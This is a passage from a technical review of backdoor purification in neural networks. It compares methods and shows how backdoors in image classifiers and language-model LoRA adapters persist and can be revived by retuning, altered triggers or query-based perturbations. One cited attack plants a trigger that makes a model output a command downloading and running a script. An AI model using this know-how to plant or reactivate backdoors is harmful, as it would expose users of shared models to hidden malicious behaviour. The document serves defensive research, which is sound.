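| Exact purification | 0.93 → 1.58 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.52 → 4.78 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

After ANP, BadNets had an ASR of 0.60% in both studies, but after retuning the ASR was 100% in one model and 3.60% in the other. Both studies used the same poisoning rate, so that can't explain the difference.

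Weaker retuning in 2026 could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues say they followed the implementation of Min and colleagues, but they don't state the number of epochs or the learning rate. They report adding clean data equal to 0.02% of the training set, which is ten images on CIFAR-10. They may have meant a fraction of 0.02, or 2%, which would match the earlier study. If 0.02% is correct, a third of the retuning set for BadNets was poisoned, and the run probably had far fewer weight updates.

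But weaker retuning can't explain the whole pattern. The same procedure brought SAU back to 96.90% on BadNets, and PAM did far worse in 2026 than in 2024, so it is odd that Zhu and colleagues name BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists well. The purified models themselves probably differed. For PAM, the step size is a plausible cause, because Min and colleagues chose it to suit the attack and the later paper doesn't report it.

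The most likely reason ANP's results differ is that it pruned more in 2026. On BadNets, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points in 2026, compared with less than half a point in 2024. Heavier pruning could have removed the neurons that detect the trigger as well as those that pass the signal on. The backdoored network also started with lower clean accuracy in 2026 (90.0%, compared with 93.7% in 2024) and had trained for twice as many epochs.

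Zhu and colleagues also compared internal activations using the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which measures how closely a purified model's response to the trigger resembles the backdoored model's. On their rescaled version, a clean model scores 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88. For BadNets, the model purified with ANP scored 0.62 and resisted retuning, while the one purified with SAU scored 0.17 and returned to a 96.90% attack success rate. ANP leaves the surviving neurons unchanged, so they may still respond to the trigger after the few connections that mattered are gone.

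ANP's good result on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to Tiny-ImageNet or GTSRB. After ANP, retuning brought the BadNets attack success rate back to 91.50% on Tiny-ImageNet and 60.68% on GTSRB, where the network was a VGG19. Retuning ANP models pruned at several thresholds, alongside a clean model and with the same images and learning rate, would show whether heavier pruning explains the 3.60% on CIFAR-10.

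## Dormant activations and altered triggers

Retuning changes the weights of the model it tests, so it shows what a purified model can quickly become. Other experiments leave the weights unchanged and either compare the purified model's internal activations with the backdoored model's or look for a slightly different trigger that still works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) did both in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* and concluded that backdoors lie dormant in purified models. They are a different team from the one behind BI-BAU, though two of them had worked on FT-SAM, one of the methods they tested.

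### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which the BI-BAU study later used to compare internal activations. Computing it takes three steps.

Zhu, Liang and Wu start by finding the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model whose activation changes most when an image carries the trigger. They then take the neurons in the same positions in the purified model and in a clean model.

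The second step compares these neurons' activations on a set of triggered images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},\qquad K=XX^{\top},\quad L=YY^{\top}$$

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per image and one column per activation value. Each column's average has been subtracted. Each entry of K measures how similarly the first model responds to a pair of images, and L does the same for the second model. A CKA of 1 means the two models have the same pattern of similarities. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that CKA stays the same if all of one model's activations are multiplied by the same factor.

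The third step puts the similarities on a common scale and averages them over the N layers:

$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{pur}-S^{(l)}_{cl}}{1-S^{(l)}_{cl}}$$

$S^{(l)}_{pur}$ is the CKA between the purified and the backdoored model in layer l, and $S^{(l)}_{cl}$ is the CKA between the clean and the backdoored model. The backdoored model has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its BEC is 1, and the clean model's is 0. If the purified model's similarity in one layer is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.3, the layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. If the clean model's similarity were 0.7 instead, the layer would contribute only about 0.33.

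Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the BEC often stayed high when the ASR was close to zero. FST combined a low ASR with a notably high BEC, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had lower BECs. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by re-initialising the final layer, whereas the other three methods resemble adversarial training and change more of the internal response. This would make FST a real counterpart to the two-number model that loses its link but keeps its detector. The explanation also fits FST's poor results under retuning.

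### What a high score can mean

A purified model could also score high simply because it descends from the backdoored one. Fine-tuning and pruning leave much of a network unchanged, including features unrelated to the trigger. A clean model trained separately develops its own features, and its neurons are in a different order. Neuron 57 may respond to the trigger in the backdoored model but do something unrelated in the clean one. The purified model keeps the backdoored model's neuron order, which gives it an advantage in similarity whether or not the backdoor remains.

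This worry is more serious because CKA centres the activations. Every image in the comparison carries the trigger, so subtracting the average also removes any response that is the same on all of them. For example, a neuron might have activations of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 on three triggered images in the backdoored model, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the purified model. The trigger's large effect has gone, but after centring, both models have −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so their CKA is 1. Much of the response to a fixed patch like the BadNets trigger could be constant in this way.

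In a real network, the trigger also changes how neurons respond to the rest of the image, so the BEC can still reflect some information about the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu also show pictures of activations in the last four convolutional layers, where a purified model and the backdoored model it came from have strong activations in similar places. The pictures are more direct evidence that the response survives, but they are only examples.

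A low BEC can also be misleading. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), ordinary CKA is sensitive to uneven rescaling of features and to duplicated or redundant features. Purification could therefore lower the BEC by changing the relative size of some activations, even if the network retains the same information about the trigger.

The 2026 results for BI-BAU help with the question of descent. Zhu and colleagues found that the BEC can fall below 0, although the 2024 paper gives its range as 0 to 1. This happens when a purified model resembles the backdoored one less than the clean model does. They therefore rescaled the BEC with an S-shaped function to keep every score between 0 and 1, and used only the last ten convolutional layers because early layers capture more general features. The clean model scores 0.12 on the new scale, and SAU scored lower than that on five of the seven attacks.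 Its lowest score, 0.04 for SSBA, corresponds to about −0.3 on the original scale.

SAU starts from the backdoored weights, so starting there doesn't by itself force a high BEC. It may still raise the scores of methods that change the model less, such as ANP, whose rescaled scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.68. Exact purification would be a good control because it also starts from those weights. If it also scored high, most of the score would reflect the shared starting point. Another control would be to repeat the comparison on ordinary images, using neurons that don't react to the trigger.

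The mismatch between BEC and re-learning isn't limited to BadNets. Averaged over the seven attacks, SAU and BI-BAU had almost the same rescaled BEC, 0.12 and 0.11, but retuning raised the ASR to 80% for SAU and only 10% for BI-BAU. Either the BEC does not capture the activations that let SAU-purified models re-learn the backdoor, or fast re-learning depends on something other than similarity to the old activations.

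### Searching for a trigger that still works

Zhu, Liang and Wu then tested whether a small change to the original trigger could make a purified model respond to it again. They searched for a single perturbation that, when added to all triggered images, would make the model assign them to the target class. In the main test, the perturbation could change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

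The study covers three kinds of attacker. The first can read the model's weights but not change them. The second can only submit images and see the model's output scores. The third prepares the perturbation on other purified models, under a different size limit, and hopes it transfers to the target. The next table gives the average ASR, in percent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, using a variant of ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%. NAD, one of the defenses in the table, is an older fine-tuning method.

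| Method | Original trigger | Altered, weights readable | Altered, queries only | Altered, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 | 99.16 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 | 99.51 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 | 85.18 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 | – |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 | 80.55 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 | 70.33 |

When the attacker could read the model's weights, the altered trigger raised the average ASR from 2.40% to 96.49% for FST and from 2.09% to 91.48% for SAU. This report omits the published transfer figures for FT-SAM because they match I-BAU's readable-weights figures to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

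The averages for Neural Cleanse and NAD need careful interpretation because neither defense had suppressed all the backdoors. After Neural Cleanse, the original trigger still worked on at least 97% of images for four of the seven attacks. In those models, high success with an altered trigger isn't evidence of a dormant backdoor, because the backdoor was still active.

The search can also miss a perturbation that exists, so a low result may not mean the backdoor is gone. Against the Input-aware attack after I-BAU, the search reached an ASR of only 21.78% with access to the model's weights, while a perturbation transferred from other models reached 99.77%. The two tests limit the perturbation differently, which may account for some of the gap. In the query-only setting, the altered trigger sometimes had a lower ASR than the original, as with Blended after NAD, where the ASR fell from 47.64%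 to 14.14%.

Adding random noise to every query gives the model's owner some protection but makes the model much less accurate on clean images. With the strongest noise that Zhu, Liang and Wu tried, the model purified with FT-SAM had a clean accuracy of 70%, and the altered Blended trigger still worked on 75% of images.

They also found that, for most attacks, an attacker who could read the model's weights could reactivate the backdoor more easily after purification methods with a higher BEC. They take this as support for the BEC as a security indicator. However, each correlation covers only six purification methods, and for some attacks, some of those methods had left the backdoor working. A model that purification has barely changed will have a high BEC and a high ASR whether or not the BEC can detect dormant backdoors.

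### How much is ordinary adversarial vulnerability

Ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples, and a single perturbation can often fool a classifier on many images. A search for an altered trigger might therefore find such a perturbation rather than one that reactivates the backdoor. To check for this, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same search on clean models. The table gives the ASR, in percent, with the altered trigger. Figures for purified models are averages over attacks and purification methods.

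| Network and dataset | Clean, weights readable | Purified, weights readable | Clean, queries only | Purified, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the search reached an attack success rate of 93.92% on purified models and 85.00% on clean ones. Clean models have no backdoor, so most of the apparent reactivation does not depend on one. When the search could only query the model, the difference was three percentage points. The Tiny-ImageNet results are much better evidence of a remaining weakness, because the search reached 71.04% on purified models and 39.76% on clean ones.

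Even these differences may be too large as estimates of dormant backdoors, because the averages include models in which the original trigger still worked. For the four methods that had reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 below 7%, it ended at 92.2% with readable weights and 58.5% with queries only, which is 7 and 1.5 points above the clean models. I-BAU's average of 84.77% is no higher than the clean models', though its one failed search against Input-aware lowers it. With queries only, SAU's 43% is below the clean models' 57%.

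SAU's result doesn't show that SAU removed the backdoor more thoroughly either. Its adversarial training can make a network harder to fool with any small perturbation, which could hide a weakness specific to the old trigger. A fairer comparison would put a clean model through the same purification and then run the search on it too.

Researchers could also run the search on a purified model with ordinary images instead of triggered ones. If the search succeeded equally often, the old trigger would be contributing nothing. If it needed a much larger perturbation, that would be good evidence that the model still responds to the old trigger. The smallest perturbation that works would be more informative here than the ASR at one perturbation limit, since Zhu, Liang and Wu found that success approaches 100% for every purification method once the limit is large enough.

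### Query-based reactivation

Min and colleagues ran into the same problem and built a control into their attack. Their query-based reactivation attack starts from a retuned copy of the purified model, in which the backdoor works again. It trains a small generator network to perturb each image so that the purified model responds to the perturbed image as the retuned copy responds to the original. The attack changes only the input and leaves the purified model's weights as they were.

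Their first version also fooled clean models, which suggested that it was partly finding ordinary adversarial perturbations. They therefore added a penalty for fooling an exactly purified model, which served as a stand-in for a clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[D\big(f_{ret}(x),\,f_{pur}(\tilde x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{ex}(\tilde x),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\phi(x)$$

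Here φ is the generator, x is an image with correct label y, $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image, and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, set to 16 of 255 brightness levels. $f_{ret}$, $f_{pur}$ and $f_{ex}$ are the retuned, purified and exactly purified models. D measures the difference between two models' outputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The first term rewards imitation of the retuned model. The second, weighted by α, grows when the exactly purified model misclassifies the perturbed image.

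On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the attack raised the ASR by an average of 66.13 percentage points across five purification methods. The perturbations had little effect on ordinary images, and the success rate on clean models stayed low with or without the trigger. This is better evidence than the altered-trigger search gives, because a perturbation that works equally well on every network would score poorly on the objective.

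The low attack success rate on clean models is not an independent check, because Min and colleagues chose α to keep success high on purified models and low on clean ones. The result shows that some perturbations succeed more often on purified models than on clean ones. But separately trained networks differ in many ways, so a perturbation might also succeed more often on one clean network than on another. Repeating the attack with a clean model in place of the purified one, and another clean model in the penalty, would show how easy it is to find such a perturbation.

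The lack of effect on ordinary images has a similar weakness. The generator takes each image as input and is trained on both ordinary and triggered images, so it could learn to detect the trigger and produce an adversarial perturbation only when the trigger is present. The purified model would then be reacting to the perturbation alone. A simple test would be to add the perturbation made for a triggered image to the same image without the trigger. If the model still predicted the target class, the old trigger's only role would have been to make the generator produce that perturbation.

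Min and colleagues overstate what the perturbation shows when they call it an accurate depiction of the weight changes needed for reactivation. The first term favors similar outputs, and very different changes to an image can produce them.

### What "query-based" leaves out

During the attack itself, the attacker only queries the purified model with perturbed images and doesn't change its weights, as Min and colleagues describe. But the objective also includes outputs from a retuned copy, and making that copy requires the purified weights or a good substitute. The penalty also requires an exactly purified model. That model is easier to obtain, since whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and may have kept the backdoored model.

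The transfer test is closer to what an outsider could do. An attacker could purify a copy of the backdoored model, prepare the perturbations on it, and use them against a model that someone else purified by another method. The average ASR in this test was 32.1%. Models purified by different methods therefore share some weakness, but the attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know which method was used.

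The attack also has limited value as separate evidence because it depends on retuning. If retuning doesn't restore the backdoor, the generator has no restored backdoor to learn from. In further tests with other networks and poisoning rates, Min and colleagues left out purified models whose ASR stayed low after retuning. The remaining results show that a perturbation can often reproduce the effect of retuning, but not how often the query attack would succeed across all purified models.

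Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 with ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 and found smaller effects. The attack raised the average ASR by 35 percentage points for SAU, 31 for BTI-DBF, 28 for ANP and 18 for PAM. Some of these models already had a high ASR, which left less room for a rise.

In Tiny-ImageNet models purified with BTI-DBF, the query attack left the ASR of both Blended and Narcissus at 0.00%, but retuning raised them to 86.60% and 96.80%. Resistance to the query attack is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed, even when the ASR is zero.

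In the same study, exact purification had an average ASR of only 1.47% after the query attack on CIFAR-10, but this may be an artefact. If the exactly purified model is both the target and the model in the penalty, as the original objective implies, one term rewards a mistake by that model and the other penalises it. The attack would then have a low success rate whether or not the backdoor remained. For Refool, the query attack reached an ASR of 4.30% on the exactly purified model, although retuning had brought the same model's ASR back to 70.80%.

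### Reactivation after invertible pruning

Later work applied a reactivation test to a pruning method designed to separate the backdoor from ordinary behaviour more carefully. The method, from *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), learns a mask meant to remove the backdoor while keeping the ordinary task. The inverse mask is meant to do the opposite. Because the two tasks share much of the network, the masks divide only some parts of it, and both leave the rest in place.

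The defender has no triggered images, so the method uses the inverse mask to create substitutes. It searches for perturbed images to which the full model and the model under the inverse mask give the same wrong label. Because that mask removes parts needed for the ordinary task, the search should favour perturbations that work through the backdoor. The method then adjusts the main mask until the pruned model classifies these images correctly, and repeats the process.

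Dunnett and colleagues tested their invertible masks, along with FT-SAM and SAU, on GTSRB with five attacks and two networks. The attacker could make unlimited queries and computed a separate perturbation for each triggered image. Across the ten cases, the ASR with these perturbations averaged 60.4% for invertible masks, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU. The masks did worst against SSBA, where the ASR was 98.19% on the ResNet and 94.42% on the MobileNet. They write that the ASR for the masks stayed below 50% in half the cases, but in their table it did so in only four of the ten.

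These figures lack a clean-model baseline. The nearest comparison is the 50.87% that Zhu, Liang and Wu obtained on clean GTSRB models with queries only. Their attack had to use one perturbation for all images, which is harder than computing one for each image, so a clean model might be fooled even more often in the 2025 test. The 60% for invertible masks could therefore come from a remaining backdoor, ordinary adversarial vulnerability or both.

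The second explanation is more plausible for SAU because of its errors outside the target class. Dunnett and colleagues also measured accuracy on the perturbed images, relative to the original model's clean accuracy. By this measure, accuracy fell by an average of 67% for SAU and 69% for invertible masks, although their ASRs differed by 20 percentage points. Many of SAU's errors were therefore in classes other than the target. A revived backdoor should send images to the attacker's class, while an adversarial perturbation that fails to do so can still leave them in any other wrong class.

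## Low-rank adapters: what a weight edit leaves behind

In the tests on image classifiers, the clean model is usually a separately trained network, so ordinary differences between two networks can look like traces of a backdoor. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way of customising language models, avoid much of this problem because the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores exactly the model that existed before the attack.

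Adapters are also a realistic way to spread a backdoor, because people share them on public model hubs. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in adapters that changed less than 0.88% of a model's parameters. They then purified the adapters by editing their weights and measured how quickly the backdoors came back.

### How an adapter works

A language model contains many weight matrices. For a matrix $W_0$, an adapter adds a second term to the output:

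$$h=W_0z+\beta BAz$$

Here z is the input to the matrix, h is the output, and β is a fixed scaling factor. If $W_0$ is 896 by 896, it holds about 803,000 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 holds only 14,336, because A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, of 896 numbers each. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. This change is always a combination of B's eight columns.

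If B is zero, the adapter adds nothing for any input, and the model's outputs are the same as the base model's. When Fu and Gao set B to zero in their poisoned adapters, the ASR fell to 0% from between 60.4% and 100%, so the backdoors depended entirely on the adapters. But zeroing B also deletes everything useful that the adapter learned, so defenders look for a smaller edit.

The base model is an exact reference for the network before the attack, but it hasn't learned the adapter's ordinary task. An adapter trained on the same task without poisoned samples is closer to what "clean model" means for image classifiers. The two references behave differently when trained on poisoned samples.

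### Defences that project out a direction

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data is often too weak to suppress a backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) derives a threshold that a LoRA update must pass to suppress the response to a trigger, and shows that standard LoRA training rarely reaches it.

Projection methods calculate an edit directly. Suppose the trigger shifts a matrix's output in a direction given by the vector u, which has length 1. The defender replaces B with

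$$B'=(I-uu^{\top})B$$

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts from each column of B the part that points along u. The adapter can then no longer push the output in that direction, whatever the input.

NEEDLE, from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, applies this idea to a model's full weight matrices. It assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. The backdoor direction b comes from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary responses. Kim and her co-authors found that b overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so simply deleting it made a model more harmful. Their edit to a weight matrix W therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of R:

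$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})b$$

The vector u is the component of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since $b^{\top}u=\|u\|^2$, multiplying W′ by $b^{\top}$ gives zero, so the edited matrix has no output along b. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because $R^{\top}u=0$. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects for drift after each one. Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR among the defences they compared, a 0% ASR on attacks that insert malicious code, and the smallest change in responses to ordinary prompts.

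Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, had earlier proposed a method that uses synthetic backdoored variants of a model to find suspicious components. Their later projection method edits the adapter's weight change, ΔW = βBA, on both sides:

$$\Delta W'=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

The left factor stops the adapter from writing along the output directions in U, and the right factor stops it from responding to the input directions in V. Fu and Gao say the method was evaluated only on the attack success rate immediately after purification. They make the same criticism of other directional defences, including NEEDLE.

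*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also works with directions but doesn't edit any weights. It compares average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find one refusal direction for the trusted base model and another for the model with the adapter attached. While the model runs, LoRA-Patch adds a fixed vector, mostly along the base model's refusal direction, to the activations in the last eight layers.

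Huo and colleagues tested LoRA-Patch against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. On three models with adapters for mathematics problems, it reduced the average ASR from 77% to 39%, from 74% to 40% and from 78% to 50%. The competing defences left the average ASR at about 72% or more. LoRA-Patch was less effective with adapters for common-sense questions, and on one model the ASR fell only from 79% to 71%. LoRA-Patch's average relative reduction in ASR also fell from 56% to 22% when the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal directions close to those of the base model.

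Since LoRA-Patch does not change the weights, the backdoor works again as soon as someone runs the adapter without the patch. The patch may work simply by making the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, with or without a trigger.

### Rank-1 projection

Fu and Gao ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They trained an adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended with the trigger, a short code comment, and was paired with the attacker's chosen answer, a command that downloads and runs a script from the internet.

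Their purification edits 168 matrices, each in the same way:

1. Run 12 ordinary instructions through the model, both as they are and with each of six suffixes, and record the adapter's output.
2. Subtract the output without the suffix from the output with it, which gives 72 differences.
3. Subtract the average difference, and find the direction $u_1$ in which the remainder varies most.
4. Project $u_1$ out of B, and leave A as it is.

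The procedure takes about five seconds and reduces the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. The 60.4% is an average over 20 suffixes, most of which only resemble the trigger, although the exact trigger worked every time before the edit. The test was run on the same 12 instructions used to calculate the edit, but the ASR also fell from 70.3% to 0% on 50 new instructions.

Surprisingly, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Polite suffixes such as "thank you" work just as well. Each of the 72 differences has the form Bδ, where δ is the change that the suffix causes in A's eight numbers. Multiplying by B stretches δ more in some directions than in others, so Bδ tends to point along B's strongest output direction. The angle θ between them satisfies

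$$\tan\theta\le\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\cdot\frac{\|\delta_\perp\|}{|\delta_1|}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are B's two largest stretching factors, $\delta_1$ is the part of δ that B stretches most, and $\delta_\perp$ is the rest. With polite suffixes, the median cosine between $u_1$ and B's strongest direction was 0.92, where 1 would mean that they coincide.

But this also means the method finds the adapter's strongest direction whether or not a backdoor uses it. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend checking for suspicious behaviour before purifying an adapter.

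The edit can also remove much of the benefit of a poisoned adapter. After purification, perplexity on ordinary answers, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, was 23.3, compared with 24.6 with no adapter and 6.1 with a clean one. A poisoned adapter that had learned a fixed answer format kept more of its benefit. Perplexity rose from 8.2 to 12.9, and the share of answers in the right format fell from 100% to 86%.

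The projection brought the ASR to 0% on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters and on InternLM2.5-1.8B. It failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the exact trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao found that this backdoor disappeared only when they shrank all of B to 30% of its size, and they conclude that it was spread over all eight of the adapter's directions. On the small Qwen model, an edit of limited size to the first eight layers even raised the ASR, from 60.4% to 70.8%, while full projection in the last eight layers alone brought it to zero.

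### One epoch on five poisoned samples

To test for re-learning, Fu and Gao merged the purified adapter into the base weights, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned samples, so one epoch has at most five weight updates. The table shows the ASR on 12 prompts, in percent, and the average loss on the poisoned samples during the first epoch.

| Starting model | ASR before | After one epoch | After two epochs | First-epoch loss |
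|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 projection of B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| Two-sided projection, directions from ΔW | 0 | 97.2 | 100 | 0.685 |
| Two-sided projection, directions from suffix differences | 0 | 91.7 | 100 | 0.480 |
| LoRA-Patch, adapted as a weight edit | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.235 |
| NEEDLE, adapted to LoRA | 58.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.080 |
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.266 |
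| Clean adapter, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |

After one epoch, the purified model gave the attacker's command on every triggered prompt, while the base model never did. Models purified with adapter versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP also returned to an ASR between 91.7% and 100%. Rounding the purified weights of B to two bits each, which destroys fine detail, still left an ASR of 91.7% after one epoch.

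The contrast held on 50 prompts and three random seeds. After one epoch, the ASR was again 100% for a purified adapter and 0% for the base model. That adapter had three triggers, and its first-epoch loss was 1.649, compared with 2.266 for the base model. So not every adapter shows a gap as large as the one between 0.399 and 2.270.

A loss of 0.399 suggests that the purified model could still predict much of the attacker's answer. If this is the usual average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 67%, compared with 10% for the base model. Training supplies the earlier tokens of the answer, so a model can have a low loss if it can continue the attacker's command, even if it would no longer start it. Fu and Gao similarly describe the erased direction as a switch from a normal reply to a fixed template.

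This complicates the comparison with image classifiers, which have already been trained on the target class. The base language model has never been trained to produce this particular command, so the purified model's head start could come from a surviving response to the trigger, from having already learned the command, or from both. Retraining with a new trigger and the old command would help separate these, but Fu and Gao don't report such a test, or how often the retrained models give the command without any trigger. Because the retraining used only poisoned samples, some models may give the command in reply to almost anything.

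The results for NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch are weak evidence about the original methods. In their version of LoRA-Patch, Fu and Gao projected the trigger direction out of the adapter's B matrix and strengthened the main direction of the adapter's ordinary output. The original LoRA-Patch does neither and left an attack success rate of 39% to 50% in its own tests, so the 0% measured before re-learning applies only to Fu and Gao's version.

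NEEDLE was designed for full-rank weights, where backdoor and ordinary behaviour can occupy hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a rank-8 adapter they share eight, and the main trigger direction and the main ordinary direction overlapped by 54.7% on average (measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them). The adapted version removes only the part of the trigger direction that doesn't overlap with the ordinary one, which explains why the backdoor still worked on 58.3% of prompts. NEEDLE's own formula removes the whole projection along the trigger direction, even when it overlaps with the protected directions. The remaining backdoor is therefore due to a weakness of the adaptation, and the rise to 100% after one epoch isn't a clear case of re-learning.

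### Why editing only B leaves a way back

Suppose an owner continues to train the purified adapter itself instead of merging it. Let g be the gradient of the loss on poisoned samples with respect to the output h. By the chain rule, the gradient for the edited matrix B′ is

$$\nabla_{B'}\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(Az)^{\top}\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the poisoned samples. The part of this gradient along the erased direction is

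$$u_1^{\top}\nabla_{B'}\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_1^{\top}g)\,(Az)^{\top}\big]$$

The projection set $u_1^{\top}B'$ to zero, but B′ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A is unchanged, so Az still responds to the trigger as before. The factor $u_1^{\top}g$ is non-zero whenever changing the output along $u_1$ would make the attacker's answer more likely. Unless the samples' contributions cancel, a training step of size η adds $-\eta\,u_1^{\top}\nabla_{B'}\mathcal{L}$ back along the erased direction. In the two-number illustration, the surviving detector a also sets how fast the link b grows back.

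For the same reason, setting B to zero restores the base model's outputs but may not restore how the model responds to further training. If the owner keeps the poisoned A and trains the same adapter again, B's gradient still depends on A's response to the trigger. In the table, the adapter with B set to zero re-learned the backdoor no faster than the base model, but only because merging had discarded A.

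Fu and Gao measured the gradient at the start of training and found a non-zero component along the erased direction in all 168 matrices. On average, that direction held 3.47% of the gradient's squared size. They compare this with the 0.11% expected for a random direction in 896 dimensions, a ratio of 31. But the matrices have outputs of 128, 896 or 4,864 dimensions, and averaging the expected share over the matrices gives about 0.28%, so the ratio is closer to 12.

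Even a new adapter on the clean base model has a non-zero gradient, or it could never learn the trigger, so a non-zero gradient alone isn't a sign of a leftover backdoor. Comparing the gradients of the purified and clean adapters along the same direction would be useful, but the study doesn't do this.

The derivation also covers a different case from the main experiments. Merging combines B′ and A into a single weight change, so the new adapter doesn't inherit A as a separate detector. Fu and Gao attribute the fast re-learning after merging to what the projection leaves in the other seven directions. After the edit, the adapter's response to the suffixes is still 58.30% of its original size. This remaining response passes through the model's layers, and the new adapter can build on it.

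### Weight size or trigger-related residue

A purified adapter could re-learn the backdoor quickly just because its change to the base weights, ΔW, is large. To test this, Fu and Gao altered adapters in ways that separate the size of ΔW from its direction. Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Adapter | Size of ΔW | ASR after one epoch (%) | After two epochs (%) | First-epoch loss |
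|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with Gaussian noise added | 10.09 | 100 | 100 | 0.057 |
| Poisoned, with uniform noise added | 10.09 | 100 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Poisoned, with B scrambled by permutation | 4.38 | 0 | 100 | 2.255 |
| Poisoned, with B scrambled by rotation | 4.38 | 0 | 100 | 2.369 |
| Clean | 10.09 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |
| Clean, with outputs randomly rotated | 10.09 | 0 | 100 | 2.309 |

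The scrambled adapters are the most informative. They are larger than the rank-1 purified adapter (size 3.46) but re-learned like the base model, so a large weight change isn't enough for fast re-learning. The clean adapter is larger still and had learned the ordinary task, so ordinary training doesn't explain the effect either. The noisy adapters are less useful because they never went through purification, and their very low loss suggests that the backdoor was working from the start.

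Fu and Gao then removed more of the adapter in six rounds. Each round erased one output direction from B and one input direction from A, both at right angles to those already erased. The residue is the size of the adapter's remaining response to the suffixes, as a share of its original size.

| Rounds | Residue (%) | Size of ΔW | ASR after one epoch (%) | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30 | 3.46 | 100 | 0.424 |
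| 2 | 36.56 | 2.93 | 100 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 28.43 | 2.51 | 75.0 | 1.236 |
| 4 | 22.72 | 2.14 | 41.7 | 1.558 |
| 5 | 16.85 | 1.77 | 8.3 | 1.770 |
| 6 | 12.36 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.978 |

As the residue fell from 58.30% to 12.36%, the ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. This is the best evidence in the study that fast re-learning depends on how much of the poisoned adapter remains. It is weaker evidence that the trigger-related part matters most, because the whole adapter was also shrinking, and B had lost two thirds of its size by the sixth round. Erasing the directions that respond least to the trigger, in the same number of rounds, would be a useful comparison.

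Editing A as well as B made little difference. After five rounds, editing B alone left a residue of 18.04% and an ASR of 16.7% (two of 12 prompts), while editing both left a residue of 16.85% and an ASR of 8.3% (one prompt). In merged adapters, the amount erased seems to matter more than the side it is erased from.

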